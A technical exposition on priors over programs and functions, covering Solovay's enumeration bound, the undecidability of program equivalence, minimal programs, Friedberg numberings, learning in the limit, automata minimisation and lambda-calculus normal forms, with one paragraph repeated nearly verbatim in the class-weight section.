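Keeping only the shortest program has a further drawback for sequences, which *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* examines. The numbers $2^{-Km(x)}$ aren't consistent probabilities. Suppose the data $x$ are the first bits of a sequence that some program prints, such as the binary digits of $\pi$. As $x$ gets longer, $Km(x)$ never decreases and never exceeds the length of that program. Since it is an integer, it eventually becomes constant. From then on, the correct next bit leaves $2^{-Km(x)}$ unchanged, while the wrong next bit still has a positive value, so the values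 for the two continuations add up to more than $2^{-Km(x)}$. The excess tends to zero as the data grow. $M$ doesn't have this problem, because each program that goes on printing contributes to exactly one of the two continuations.

### Programs that enumerate sets

Functions on infinitely many inputs most closely resemble another problem with unending output, which Robert Solovay studied in 1977. In that problem, machines print natural numbers, either forever or until they stop. A machine *enumerates* a set $A$ if the numbers it prints are exactly the members of $A$. Let $D(A)$ be the length of the shortest input on which an optimal machine enumerates $A$, and let $R(A)$ be the probability that an optimal machine enumerates $A$ when it reads coin flips. For finite strings and halting machines, the corresponding quantities agree by the coding theorem. For enumeration, only the upper bound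 on $-\log_2 R(A)$ is easy to prove. It is at most $D(A)$ plus a logarithmic term, because the coin flips may spell out the shortest input.

De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro had shown that if $R(A)$ is positive, then some program enumerates $A$ without any randomness, but their proof gives no bound on its length. Solovay proved that

$$D(A) \le 3 \log_2 \frac{1}{R(A)} + O\Big(\log \log \frac{1}{R(A)}\Big).$$

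For finite sets, the same method gives a factor of 2. In *Enumerating Complexity Revisited*, Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov prove that any such bound for finite sets also holds for infinite sets with the same leading factor, which lowers Solovay's factor from 3 to 2.

This bound covers functions because converting between a program for $f$ and an enumerator of its input-output pairs adds only a constant number of bits. Running the program on all inputs in parallel enumerates the pairs, and running the enumerator until the pair with the desired input appears computes $f$. So if the programs for $f$ together weigh $2^{-k}$, some program of $2k$ bits, give or take a term of order $\log k$, computes $f$. A function with class weight $2^{-50}$ has a program of roughly 100 bits, but the bound doesn't guarantee one of 60. $S(f)$ could therefore be as small as roughly the square of $W(f)$,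 whereas for finite strings $S$ is at least a constant fraction of $W$.

Solovay's extra 1 comes from the step from finite to infinite sets. To estimate $R(A)$ for an infinite set, he cut the machine off after a certain number of steps and looked only at the numbers up to some $n$. The estimates are reliable only if the cut-off times suit $A$, and describing suitable times takes another $\log_2 (1/R(A))$ bits. The proof by Shekhovtsov and colleagues doesn't use cut-off times.

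At each stage of the computation, the randomized machine has enumerated a finite set of numbers for each sequence of coin flips, and the deterministic machine has enumerated one for each input of at most $l$ bits. There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ such inputs. These sets can only grow, because neither machine can remove a number it has printed. Suppose that the randomized machine enumerates an infinite set $A$ with probability at least $2^{-k}$. The aim is to show that either the deterministic machine also enumerates $A$ on one of these inputs, which means that $D(A) \le l$, or some finite subset $F$ of $A$ is as likely as $A$ to be the randomized machine's final set, up to a constant factor, but is not the deterministic machine's final set on any of these inputs.

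The proof constructs a new randomized machine in which every ant has a slow copy that trails behind it. A slow ant is either free or frozen, and two rules govern its movements:

- *Collecting.* Suppose that for some finite set $F$, free slow ants with a total mass of at least $2^{-k-2}$ sit at subsets of $F$, while their fast originals have already reached sets that contain $F$. Then all these slow ants move to $F$ and freeze there.
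- *Scattering.* If a cat sits exactly at a set where slow ants are frozen, these ants become free and jump to the current positions of their fast originals.

The slow copies of the ants heading for $A$ can't all remain free from some time on. If they did, each would come to rest at a finite subset of $A$, and for a large enough $n$, a mass of at least $2^{-k-2}$ would rest at subsets of the set of members of $A$ up to $n$ while the originals had moved past that set. The collecting rule would then freeze these copies. So at least one slow copy either scatters infinitely often or stays frozen forever.

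Suppose it scatters infinitely often. There are only finitely many cats, so one cat must cause infinitely many of the scatterings. Each time, that cat's position equals the slow ant's, which is a subset of $A$ and contains everything the fast original had enumerated by the previous scattering. The cat's positions therefore grow to exactly $A$, and $D(A) \le l$.

Suppose instead that the ant stays frozen at some finite set $F$. A visit from a cat would scatter the ant, so no cat visits $F$ again, and therefore no input of at most $l$ bits enumerates $F$. The ants that froze with this one also stay at $F$, and their total mass is at least $2^{-k-2}$. So $F$ is a finite subset of $A$ that random flips produce with nearly the same probability as $A$, but it has no short deterministic description. A bound for finite sets rules this out once $l is large enough, so the other case must hold.

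The construction requires only the numbers $k$ and $l$. To carry a bound over from finite sets, one can compute $l$ from $k$ and write down $k$ in about $\log k$ bits, so the leading factor doesn't change. The construction also implies that every enumerable set has a finite subset that is at least as hard to describe deterministically and almost as easy to hit at random.

The remaining question is about finite sets, and an earlier result turns it into a game. Bob moves a unit mass of ants, which he can divide as he likes, and Alice moves a fixed number of cats. All start at the empty set and can move only to larger sets. Alice wins if, after each of her moves, there is a cat at every set that holds at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the ants. She needs at least $1/\varepsilon$ cats, since Bob can begin by spreading the ants evenly over $1/\varepsilon$ different sets. That many aren't always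 enough, since Bob can beat four cats when $\varepsilon = 1/4$. Alice can always win with a constant times $1/\varepsilon^2$ cats.

The factor 2 in the bound on $D$ comes from the exponent 2 in this strategy. If Alice had a computable strategy with about $(1/\varepsilon)^\alpha$ cats for some smaller $\alpha$, the factor would drop to $\alpha$ for both finite and infinite sets, and therefore for functions. If Bob could beat a constant times $(1/\varepsilon)^\alpha$ cats for arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$, the factor couldn't be less than $\alpha$. Solovay's method relies on a related game in which Alice provably needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ sets, so it can't give a factor below 2, but this lower bound doesn't carry over to the game with cats and ants. The best factor is between 1 and 2. If it is 1, enumerable sets behave almost like finite strings, except that the gap is logarithmic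 instead of constant.

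## Why program equivalence cannot be decided

Merging equivalent programs requires knowing which programs are equivalent, and no algorithm can determine this for every pair. The proof starts from the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program $p$ ever halts on a given input $x$. Suppose an algorithm could always answer it. We could then write a program $d$ that takes the text of any program and uses the algorithm to check whether that program halts on its own text. $d$ then loops forever if the program halts, and halts if it doesn't. Given its own text, $d$ would halt if and only if it didn't halt. This is a contradiction, so no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

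An equivalence test would solve the halting problem. For any program $p$ and input $x$, let $q$ be the program that takes a number $n$, runs $p$ on $x$ for $n$ steps, and returns 1 if $p$ has halted by then and 0 otherwise. We can write $q$ without knowing whether $p$ halts. If $p$ never halts on $x$, then $q$ is equivalent to "return 0". If $p$ halts after 5,000 steps, $q$ returns 1 on every input from 5,000 on. So we could find out whether $p$ halts on $x$ by testing whether $q$ is equivalent to "return 0".

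This $q$ halts on every input, so equivalence is undecidable even among programs that always halt. Liu's *An Enumeration of the Primitive Recursive Functions without Repetition* relies on this for the primitive recursive functions, those computable using only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before the loop starts. Programs written this way cannot loop forever, yet no algorithm can decide whether a given one always returns 0.

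*Rice's theorem* extends the result to extensional properties, which are those that equivalent programs always share. Any such property is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. To prove this, suppose that a program that never halts on any input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let $g$ be a program that has the property. Given $p$ and $x$, we can write a program that first runs $p$ on $x$, ignores the result, and then runs $g$ on its own input. If $p$ halts on $x$, the new program is equivalent to $g$ and has the property. If not, the new program never halts on any input and lacks the property. A test for the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

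Being equivalent to $g$ is an extensional property, so the equivalence class of $g$ is undecidable for every $g$. Some intensional properties are decidable. For example, we can decide whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776 by running it for seven steps.

Rice's theorem also depends on the language, because the proof has to assemble the new program mechanically from $p$, $x$ and $g$. Ordinary languages allow this, but Jain and Stephan (2008), in *Numberings Optimal for Learning*, give an artificial language that doesn't. Its programs enumerate sets of numbers. Program 0 enumerates nothing. Every other program consists of a number $d$ and an ordinary program $e$, and enumerates $d$ together with everything that $e$ enumerates. Every enumerable set still has a program, but only program 0 enumerates the empty set, so we can decide whether a program enumerates the empty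 set by checking whether it is program 0.

### Why equivalence is harder than halting

Halting has a one-sided test: if $p$ halts on $x$, running it will eventually show this. The statement has the form "there is a $t$ such that $p$ halts on $x$ within $t$ steps", and an algorithm can check the condition for each $t$. Logicians call statements of this form $\Sigma_1$. The statement that $p$ halts on every input has the form "for every $n$ there is a $t$", followed by a checkable condition, which makes it $\Pi_2$. *Friedberg's Enumeration without Duplication* (2019) explains that the equality of two enumerable sets is also $\Pi_2$. So is the equivalence of two programs:

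> For every input $n$ and every $s$, if either program halts on $n$ within $s$ steps, then there is a $t$ such that the other halts on $n$ within $t$ steps with the same output.

Testing can't confirm that two programs are equivalent, because there are infinitely many inputs. Running both until their outputs differ refutes equivalence only if both halt on some input where they differ. Suppose $p$ returns 7 and $q$ is still running after a billion steps. Then $q$ may return 7 later, or it may run forever, in which case the programs are inequivalent but no finite run shows it. So inequivalence has no one-sided test either, except among programs that always halt.

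For example, suppose a program takes $n$, searches for two primes above $n$ that differ by 2, and returns 0 when it finds them. This program is equivalent to "return 0" if and only if there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Every other $\Pi_2$ statement has a similar program, which searches for a suitable $t$ for each $n$. An equivalence test would therefore settle every $\Pi_2$ statement, which makes equivalence *$\Pi_2$-complete*.

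A *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that answers every question about whether an ordinary program halts, would let us detect every inequivalent pair of programs. For each input in turn, we could find out whether each program halts, run those that do, and compare the results. If the programs are equivalent, though, this search would never end. No other method using the oracle could decide equivalence either. An equivalence test for ordinary programs would solve the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle, because "this oracle machine never halts" is a $\Pi_2$ statement and can therefore be restated as an equivalence between ordinary programs. Machines with a halting oracle can't solve that problem, for the same reason as before.

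### Canonical forms and class weights

No algorithm can compute a canonical form for every program, because comparing canonical forms would decide equivalence. This holds whether the canonical form is the shortest equivalent program, the fastest, or any other representative. Conversely, an equivalence test could be used to compute a canonical form for any program $p$ by going through all programs in a fixed order and taking the first one equivalent to $p$. An algorithm can still merge some equivalent programs, such as those that a fixed theory proves equivalent, but it will always leave other equivalent programs separate.

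The difficulty of deciding program equivalence also makes the class weight $W(f)$ hard to compute. Suppose $f$ is total, so it has a value for every input. A program computes $f$ if for every $n$ there is a $t$ such that the program halts on $n$ within $t$ steps and returns $f(n)$. This is a $\Pi_2$ condition, so with a halting oracle we can eventually find every program that fails it. We start with the total prior probability of all programs and subtract $2^{-|p|}$ whenever we find that $p$ doesn't halt on some input or returns the wrong value. The remainder decreases towards $W(f)$, so a halting oracle lets us approximate $W(f)$ from above.

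Without an oracle, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and approximate the class weight of its function from below. To see why, let $r$ be a positive fraction smaller than the class weight of the zero function, which returns 0 on every input. Since all class weights add up to at most 1, fewer than $1/r$ functions have a class weight above $r$. Choose a positive number $c$ such that none of these functions returns $c$ on all sufficiently large inputs. For any program $p$ and input $x$, write a program $q$ that returns 0 on input $n$ if $p$ hasn't halted on $x$ within $n$ steps, and $c$ otherwise. If $p$ never halts on $x$, then $q$ computes the zero function, whose class weight is above $r$. If $p$ does halt, then $q$ returns $c$ on all sufficiently large inputs, so the class weight of its function is at most $r$. An algorithm that approximated this class weight from below would therefore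 eventually exceed $r$ exactly when $p$ never halts on $x$. Running it alongside $p$ would decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do without an oracle.

If $p$ never halts on $x$, then $q$ computes the zero function, and its class weight is above $r$. If $p$ does halt on $x$, then $q$ returns $c$ from some input on, so its class weight is at most $r$. Approximations of the class weight from below would therefore eventually exceed $r$ if and only if $p$ never halts on $x$. We could solve the halting problem by running $p$ on $x$ while computing these approximations, and waiting until either $p$ halts or an approximation exceeds $r$.

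The proof uses only that the zero function has positive weight and that the weights add up to at most 1, so it also applies to the shortest-program prior $S$ and the canonical prior $C$. By contrast, an algorithm can approximate the universal prior $M(x)$ from below. The obstacle does not prevent prediction with $W$, because the program prior makes the same predictions without grouping programs. $S$ and $C$ have no such easy alternative, since leaving out duplicates requires identifying them.

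### Shortest programs

Put all programs in order of length, with programs of equal length in alphabetical order, and call a program *minimal* if no earlier program is equivalent to it. Each equivalence class then has exactly one minimal program, which is one of its shortest. Teutsch and Zimand (2014), in *On approximate decidability of minimal programs*, credit Blum with showing in 1967 that no algorithm can list infinitely many minimal programs. (It can list finitely many, if someone has supplied them.)

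Suppose an algorithm could list infinitely many minimal programs, meaning programs with no shorter equivalent. For each number $k$, consider the program "run that algorithm until it lists a program of more than $k$ bits, then run the listed program on the input". This program consists of some fixed instructions and the number $k$, so its length grows in proportion to $\log k$ and is less than $k$ bits for large $k$. But it is equivalent to the listed program, which has more than $k$ bits, so the listed program isn't minimal, contradicting the assumption. *Immunity and Hyperimmunity for Sets of Minimal Indices* (Stephan and Teutsch, 2008) extends Blum's result to kinds of listing that no ordinary algorithm can carry out.

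Recognizing minimal programs is as hard as deciding equivalence. According to Teutsch (2007), in *Noncomputable Spectral Sets*, the result goes back to Meyer in 1972. Suppose a device could tell whether any given program is minimal. It could be used in two steps, which follow the proof that Teutsch and Zimand give:

1. *Solving the halting problem.* Given $p$ and $x$, write a program $q$ that returns 1 on input $n$ if $p$ halts on $x$ within $n$ steps, and otherwise loops forever. Take all minimal programs up to and including $q$ in the order, apart from the one that never halts on anything. Run them on all inputs in parallel until each has halted on some input, and let $N$ be the largest of these inputs. If $p$ halts on $x$, one of these programs is equivalent to $q$, so it can halt only on inputs at least as large as the running time of $p$. So $p$ halts within $N$ steps or not at all.
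2. *Deciding equivalence.* Given any program, take all minimal programs up to and including it. Exactly one is equivalent to it. The solution to the halting problem exposes the others one by one, and the last one left is the canonical form. Two programs are equivalent if this procedure gives the same result for both.

The length of the shortest program found so far for a string falls towards $K$, whereas the natural estimate for a function rises. With a halting oracle, one can find the first program that agrees with $p$ on all inputs up to $s$. As $s$ grows, this candidate can only move later in the order of programs, and it eventually settles on the minimal program equivalent to $p$. Teutsch and Zimand prove that no approximation from above exists, even with a halting oracle.

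Teutsch and Zimand also ask whether an algorithm could produce a short list of candidates that contains the minimal program. For strings, an algorithm can compute a list, at most quadratic in the string's length, that contains a program for the string within a constant number of bits of the shortest. For functions, no algorithm can always produce a list of constant size that contains the minimal program. Teutsch and Zimand prove a stronger bound for languages into which every other language translates with at most a constant number of extra bits. In these languages, for infinitely many programs, the list must have at least on the order of $n^2$ entries, where $n$ is the program's length in bits. In one such language, it needs on the order of $2^n$ entries, which is close to the number of all programs of that length. They leave open whether an algorithm could always produce a list of polynomial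 size that contains an equivalent program nearly as short as possible.

### A list without repetitions

Although no algorithm can decide whether two programs compute the same function, Friedberg (1958) proved in *Three Theorems on Recursive Enumeration* that there is a computable list in which every partial computable function appears exactly once. Such a list is now called a *Friedberg numbering*. Computable here means that a single algorithm takes a position $j$ and an input $n$ and returns the value of the $j$th function at $n$, if it has one. The list cannot be made by going through all programs and crossing out the duplicates, because that would require an equivalence test.

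Liu describes a simpler construction for the primitive recursive functions. Step $t$ adds the first program that differs from every program already listed on at least one of the inputs $0, 1, \dots, t-1$. An algorithm can check this because all these programs halt. No function appears twice, because each new program differs from those already listed on some checked input. Every function also appears. If a program is never added, then at every late step it agrees with some listed program on all the inputs checked. That listed program must come earlier in the original order, since otherwise the construction would have chosen the omitted program. Only finitely many programs come earlier, so one of them agrees with the omitted program on the inputs checked at infinitely many steps, and hence on all inputs.

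This method fails for partial functions, because an algorithm may never detect that one program halts where another doesn't. *Game Arguments in Some Existence Theorems of Friedberg Numberings* (Imamura, 2015) presents a short proof by Alexander Shen that avoids this problem with a trick of Martin Kummer's. The new list can be pictured as a table with a row for each function and a column for each input. The algorithm fills in cells over time and can't erase them, and a cell stays empty forever if the function has no value there.

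A separate process for each program $i$ in the ordinary order reserves an unused row and copies the values of program $i$ into it as they appear. Let $k$ be the number of rows the process has abandoned so far. Whenever the known values of program $i$ match those of some earlier program on the first $k$ inputs, the process abandons its row and reserves a new one. If program $i$ is equivalent to an earlier program, this happens infinitely often, so the process never keeps a row. Otherwise, program $i$ differs from each earlier program on some input. Once $k$ exceeds all these inputs and the values there have appeared, the process keeps its row permanently and completes the copy.

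Every function now has exactly one permanent row, but the abandoned rows still contain fragments that may repeat other functions. Kummer's trick turns these fragments into *odd* functions, which have values on a finite, odd number of inputs. Before abandoning a row, a process fills in a few more cells so that the row becomes an odd function that isn't in the table yet. This is always possible, because any finite fragment extends to infinitely many odd functions. To keep the copied functions from being odd, the algorithm holds back one value whenever a program has produced an odd number of values, and releases it when another value arrives. A last process adds any missing odd functions, so that every function, odd or not, appears exactly once.

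Two functions on this list are equal only if their positions are the same, so comparing them is trivial. Turning a position $j$ into an ordinary program is also easy, since the program can run the construction and return the values in row $j$. But no algorithm can find the position of every ordinary program's function, because comparing the positions for two programs would then decide whether they are equivalent. Liu uses this argument for the list of primitive recursive functions and notes that it also applies to Friedberg's theorem.

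Friedberg numberings also can't always be computably translated into each other. Goncharov, Lempp and Solomon explain in *Friedberg Numberings of Families of n-Computably Enumerable Sets* that Friedberg numberings are minimal under computable translation, meaning that if a list of the same functions translates into a Friedberg numbering, then the Friedberg numbering translates back into that list. Imamura also proves Marian Pour-El's theorem that there are two Friedberg numberings with no computable translation in either direction. The proof of the invariance theorem for $K$ relies on a translator between any two universal machines, so it doesn't carry over to Friedberg numberings.

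### A prior on Friedberg positions

A Friedberg numbering gives a prior that counts each function once and needs no equivalence test. The prior gives the function $f$ at position $j$ in the numbering the weight $F(f) = 2^{-|j|}$, where $|j|$ is the length of the codeword for $j$ in a prefix-free code. An algorithm can go through the numbering in order and mix the functions' predictions with these weights.

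The ordinary priors *dominate* $F$, which means that they give every function at least a constant fraction of its weight under $F$. If the instructions for reading row $j$ take $c$ bits, every function has an ordinary program of $|j| + c$ bits, so

$$W(f) \ge S(f) \ge 2^{-c}\,F(f).$$

The reverse argument would need a translator from programs to positions, and none exists. The reverse inequality also fails for every constant. Suppose some computable function $g$ gave, for every program $p$, an upper bound $g(p)$ on the position of the function that $p$ computes. For each $k$, let $J$ be one more than the largest value of $g(p)$ over all programs of at most $k$ bits. The program "compute $J$ from $k$ and return the values in row $J$" needs only about $\log k$ bits plus a constant. For large $k$, this is at most $k$ bits, so the program's function should have a position below $J$. But its only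 position is $J$, so no such $g$ exists. This also follows from a theorem of Teutsch and Zimand. They show that Blum's result holds in any list where such a $g$ exists, but it can't hold in a Friedberg numbering, where every position is minimal.

So some functions with short programs appear so late in the list that no computable function of the program bounds their position. $F$ gives these functions tiny weights, which weakens the usual guarantee for Bayesian mixtures. A mixture that gives the true hypothesis weight $w$ assigns any data at least $w$ times the probability that the truth assigns, so its total log loss exceeds that of the truth by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. Under $F$, no algorithm can bound $\log_2(1/w)$ from the length of the true function's program. $F$ removes every duplicate, but it measures simplicity poorly because a function's weight depends on when the construction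 happened to reserve its row.

### Learning in the limit

Duplicates can be useful to a learner. In a model that E. Mark Gold introduced, a learner receives the values $f(0), f(1), f(2), \dots$ of an unknown function one at a time and outputs a program as its current conjecture after each value. In *explanatory* learning, the learner must eventually settle on one correct program. In *behaviourally correct* learning, it must eventually output only correct programs, but it may keep switching between them forever. John Case and Carl Smith found in 1983 that behaviourally correct learners can learn more.

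One example is the class of total functions $f$ for which $f(0)$ encodes a program that computes $f$ correctly except on at most one input, where it may return a wrong value or never halt. After seeing the values up to $n$, a switching learner can conjecture a program that returns the known values for inputs up to $n$ and runs the program $f(0)$ on all others. Once the data include the exceptional input, if there is one, all its conjectures are correct, although each contains a longer table of known values than the last.

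A settling learner would eventually have to stop extending the table. This would be easy if the program returned a wrong value on the exceptional input, because running it would reveal the error and one correction would be enough. But if the program never halts on that input, the learner can't tell this from a slow computation.

No settling learner can learn this class. For any learner, a standard theorem about self-reference lets us write a program $e$ that returns its own code on input 0. The program leaves its output on the next input undecided, as a hole, and returns 0 on later inputs, one after another. As it does so, it simulates the learner on two ways of filling the hole, with a 0 or with a 1, each followed by zeros. If the learner changes its conjecture in either simulation, $e$ fills the hole with the value from that simulation and leaves a new hole further on. If this happens infinitely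 often, $e$ computes a total function on which the learner never settles. Otherwise, one hole stays open forever. Both ways of filling it give functions in the class, but the learner settles on the same program for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

A switching learner can learn these additional classes because it never has to find out whether its new conjecture is equivalent to its old one. It loses this advantage in a Friedberg numbering, where each function has only one position. Jain and Stephan (2007), in *Learning in Friedberg Numberings*, note that a learner whose conjectures are all correct from some point on must then keep repeating the function's position, so it has settled. Classes that require endless switching therefore cannot be learned in any Friedberg numbering.

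Jain and Stephan study learners that see the members of an unknown enumerable set in any order and conjecture programs for it. They prove that every class of sets a settling learner can learn is also learnable in some Friedberg numbering. Freivalds, Kinber and Wiehagen had proved the corresponding result for functions.

This holds even though no algorithm can translate ordinary programs into Friedberg positions, because the learner only has to be right eventually and can revise its translation. The learner can assume that a computation never halts until it sees the computation halt, so each assumption changes at most once. If a translation needs only finitely many answers from a halting oracle, these guesses will eventually all be correct. Jain and Stephan first construct a list, suited to the class, in which a halting oracle can decide equivalence, and then use the same oracle to translate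 the list into a Friedberg numbering.

No single Friedberg numbering works for all these classes. For each numbering, Jain and Stephan find a class that some settling learner can learn from ordinary programs but no settling learner can learn in that numbering. In some Friedberg numberings, every learnable class contains only finitely many infinite sets. Learners allowed only one conjecture do even worse, since they can learn some classes from ordinary programs that they cannot learn in any Friedberg numbering.

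In their 2008 paper, Jain and Stephan also show that one can mechanically convert every settling learner into a given list exactly when a halting oracle can translate every other list into it. A Friedberg numbering can't be such a list, because the oracle could then decide whether any two ordinary programs are equivalent by translating them into positions in the numbering and comparing the positions. Equivalence is undecidable even with a halting oracle.

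### Languages with decidable equivalence

Equivalence can be decidable in weaker languages. If there are only finitely many inputs and every program halts, one can compare all the outputs, although $n$-bit inputs require $2^n$ comparisons. For polynomials with integer coefficients, one can multiply out and collect terms. For example, $(x+1)^2 - 1$ and $x(x+2)$ both become $x^2 + 2x$.

Equivalence can be decided for finite automata, even though they have infinitely many possible inputs. A *deterministic finite automaton* reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Some states are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the whole string. Two automata are equivalent if they accept the same strings.

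Suppose two deterministic finite automata have $m$ and $n$ states and run side by side on the same string. Together they can be in at most $mn$ pairs of states. If they disagree on some string, a shortest such string never leads to the same pair twice, because removing the part between the two visits would give a shorter string on which they disagree. So it has fewer than $mn$ symbols, and testing all strings shorter than $mn$ decides equivalence, though there are much faster methods. In a universal language, no algorithm can compute a bound of this kind from the two programs.

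Automata also have a computable canonical form, the *minimal automaton*:

1. Delete every state that the automaton can't reach from its starting state.
2. Divide the remaining states into accepting and non-accepting ones.
3. If two states in the same group lead to different groups on the same symbol, separate them. Repeat this until no group needs splitting.
4. Turn each group into a single state, and number the new states in the order in which a fixed search from the starting state reaches them.

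For example, an automaton can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s by counting them modulo 4. It has states 0, 1, 2 and 3 and accepts in states 0 and 2. The second step gives the groups {0, 2} and {1, 3}. Reading a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and reading a 1 always leads to the other group, so no group needs splitting and the result has two states. Every other automaton for the same task leads to the same two-state automaton.

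All three priors on functions are therefore computable for automata, at least to any desired precision, but they still differ. Suppose a minimal automaton has 16 states and reads 0s and 1s. Each state needs 4 bits for each of its two successors and 1 bit to say whether it is accepting, for a total of 144 bits plus a fixed header that gives the number of states. If the starting state always comes first, there are $15!$ ways to number the others, about 1.3 trillion, and each gives a different text of the same length. The class weight is more than a trillion times the weight of a shortest text, and this factor grows without limit with the number of states. The coding theorem keeps the corresponding factor bounded for strings, but its proof uses a machine that searches through all programs, which no finite automaton can do.

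## Merging programs by rewriting them

No algorithm can merge every pair of equivalent programs in a universal language, but simple rules can merge many of them. The lambda calculus is convenient for stating such rules because its programs, or *terms*, have only three forms: a variable $x$, a function $\lambda x.\,M$ that takes $x$ and returns $M$, and an application $M\,N$ of $M$ to $N$. Applications group to the left, so $M\,N\,P$ means $(M\,N)\,P$. The pure calculus has no built-in numbers or truth values, so functions represent them. The *Church booleans* are $\lambda x.\lambda y.\,x$ for true, which returns the first of two arguments, and $\lambda x.\lambda y.\,y$ for false, which returns the second. The *Church numeral* $n$ is the function that takes $f$ and $x$ and applies $f$ to $x$ $n$ times. For example, 2 is $\lambda f.\lambda x.\,f(f\,x)$. With numbers represented this way, terms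 can express every computable function.

### Variable names

*Alpha-conversion* renames a bound variable throughout its function. The new name must not clash with another one. For example, renaming $y$ to $x$ turns true, $\lambda x.\lambda y.\,x$, into false, $\lambda x.\lambda x.\,x$, because the last $x$ now belongs to the inner function.

This asymmetry can skew a prior. Suppose the language has $m$ variable names. True has $m(m-1)$ spellings because its two names must differ. False has $m^2$ because it can use the same name twice. If all names take equally many bits, the class weight of false is $m/(m-1)$ times that of true, so false is twice as probable with two names and 4% more probable with 26.

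If names differ in length, the result also depends on how we merge the spellings. Suppose there are infinitely many names $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and $x_i$ takes $i$ bits. The three rules for weighting a class then give three different answers:

- Summing all spellings favours false by 7 to 4. Apart from a common factor, false gets $\sum_i 2^{-i} \cdot \sum_j 4^{-j} = 1/3$. True gets the same sum without the cases where the two names coincide, which is $1/3 - \sum_i 8^{-i} = 4/21$.
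- Keeping only the shortest spelling favours false by 2 to 1, because $\lambda x_1.\lambda x_1.\,x_1$ spends 3 bits on names and $\lambda x_1.\lambda x_2.\,x_1$ spends 4.
- Keeping only the spelling that introduces $x_1, x_2, \dots$ in order favours true by 2 to 1, because false is now $\lambda x_1.\lambda x_2.\,x_2$ and spends 5 bits.

Nicolaas de Bruijn's notation uses no variable names. It replaces each variable with a number, its *de Bruijn index*, which counts the $\lambda$s from the variable outward to the one that binds it, inclusive. True becomes $\lambda\lambda 2$ and false becomes $\lambda\lambda 1$. Terms that differ only in the names of their bound variables have the same text, so the notation gives a computable canonical form for alpha-equivalence.

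*Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) encodes this notation in bits. A $\lambda$ is 00, an application is 01, and the variable with index $i$ is $i$ ones followed by a zero. The code is prefix-free, so it directly gives a prior over programs. False is 000010 (6 bits) and true is 0000110 (7 bits). The notation has no variable names, but the text for false is still twice as probable as the text for true. If we counted the $\lambda$s from the outside inward instead, the two lengths would swap.

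Tromp also gives a code for combinatory logic, another language, which has no variables. Its programs combine two basic functions, $K$ and $S$, with the rules $K\,x\,y = x$ and $S\,x\,y\,z = x\,z\,(y\,z)$. $K$ behaves like true and takes 2 bits. $S\,K$ behaves like false, because $S\,K\,x\,y = K\,y\,(x\,y) = y$, and it takes 5 bits. So in this code the shortest program for true is 8 times as probable as the shortest program for false.

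### Normal forms

Beta-reduction, which substitutes an argument into a function's body, turns true applied to $P$ and $Q$ into $(\lambda y.\,P)\,Q$ and then into $P$. A term may have several places to reduce, and the choice can determine whether reduction finishes. Let $\Omega$ be $(\lambda x.\,x\,x)(\lambda x.\,x\,x)$, which reduces to itself. False applied to $\Omega$ and $P$ gives $P$ if we reduce from the outside, but if we keep reducing $\Omega$ we never finish.

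Different reduction orders can't lead to different results, though. The *Church–Rosser theorem* states that if a term reduces to $N_1$ by one route and to $N_2$ by another, then some term can be reached from both. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are normal forms, neither can be reduced further, so they must be the same term. A term therefore has at most one normal form, up to the names of its variables. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary term has a normal form, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* compares to the halting problem.

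Terms with the same normal form are equivalent, but some equivalent terms have different normal forms. For example, $\lambda f.\,f$ and $\lambda f.\lambda x.\,f\,x$ are both normal forms, and applying either to $f$ and then to $x$ gives $f\,x$. A further rule, *eta-reduction*, merges them by replacing $\lambda x.\,M\,x$ with $M$ whenever $x$ doesn't occur in $M$.

Other duplicates remain because programs can agree on all their intended inputs, such as booleans or numerals, and differ on other terms. With Church booleans, "$a$ and $b$" is $\lambda a.\lambda b.\,a\,b\,\text{false}$, and "$b$ and $a$" is $\lambda a.\lambda b.\,b\,a\,\text{false}$. These are different 19-bit normal forms that agree on all four pairs of truth values. They disagree if $a$ is a function that ignores two arguments and returns true, and $b$ is one that ignores two arguments and returns false. Corrado Böhm proved in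 1968 that if two normal forms still differ after eta-reduction, there are arguments on which one returns true and the other false. So if any term may serve as input, beta- and eta-reduction merge all equivalent programs that have normal forms.

Some useful programs have no normal form. A *fixpoint operator* $Y$ satisfies $Y f = f(Y f)$, which lets a program refer to itself. Tromp compares Haskell Curry's 25-bit version with Alan Turing's 30-bit version. Both unfold to $f(f(f(\dots)))$ forever, and no sequence of beta steps, forward or backward, leads from one to the other.

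### A prior on normal forms only

The shortest terms that reduction merges into another term have 10 bits. The terms $(\lambda x.\,x)(\lambda x.\,x)$ and $\lambda x.\,(\lambda x.\,x)\,x$ both reduce to $\lambda x.\,x$, which has 4 bits. Adding the weights of these duplicates to that of $\lambda x.\,x$ raises it from 64/1024 to 66/1024, while discarding them leaves it unchanged.

Duplicates become much more common as terms get longer. In OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, Tromp's *A114852* (2006) counts 3,288,605 closed terms of exactly 34 bits, where *closed* means that a $\lambda$ binds every variable. Only 399,498 of them are normal forms (Tromp's *A195691*, 2011), while 3,277,997 have a normal form (Tromp's *A333958*, 2020). A search restricted to normal forms would therefore skip 88% of the closed terms of this length. A prior restricted to normal forms would discard the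 same terms, and a function can lose almost all of its weight as a result.

One of the discarded terms is $(\lambda x.\,x\,x\,x\,x)\,2$. The numeral $m$ applied to the numeral $n$ gives $n^m$, so the term reduces as follows:

$$(\lambda x.\,x\,x\,x\,x)\,2 \;\to\; 2\,2\,2\,2 \;\to\; 4\,2\,2 \;\to\; 16\,2 \;\to\; 65{,}536.$$

The first term has 34 bits. The numeral $n$ takes $5n + 6$ bits, so the normal form, the numeral for 65,536, has 327,686 bits. A prior that adds up duplicates gives the number 65,536 a weight of at least $2^{-34}$, whereas a prior on normal forms gives it only $2^{-327{,}686}$.

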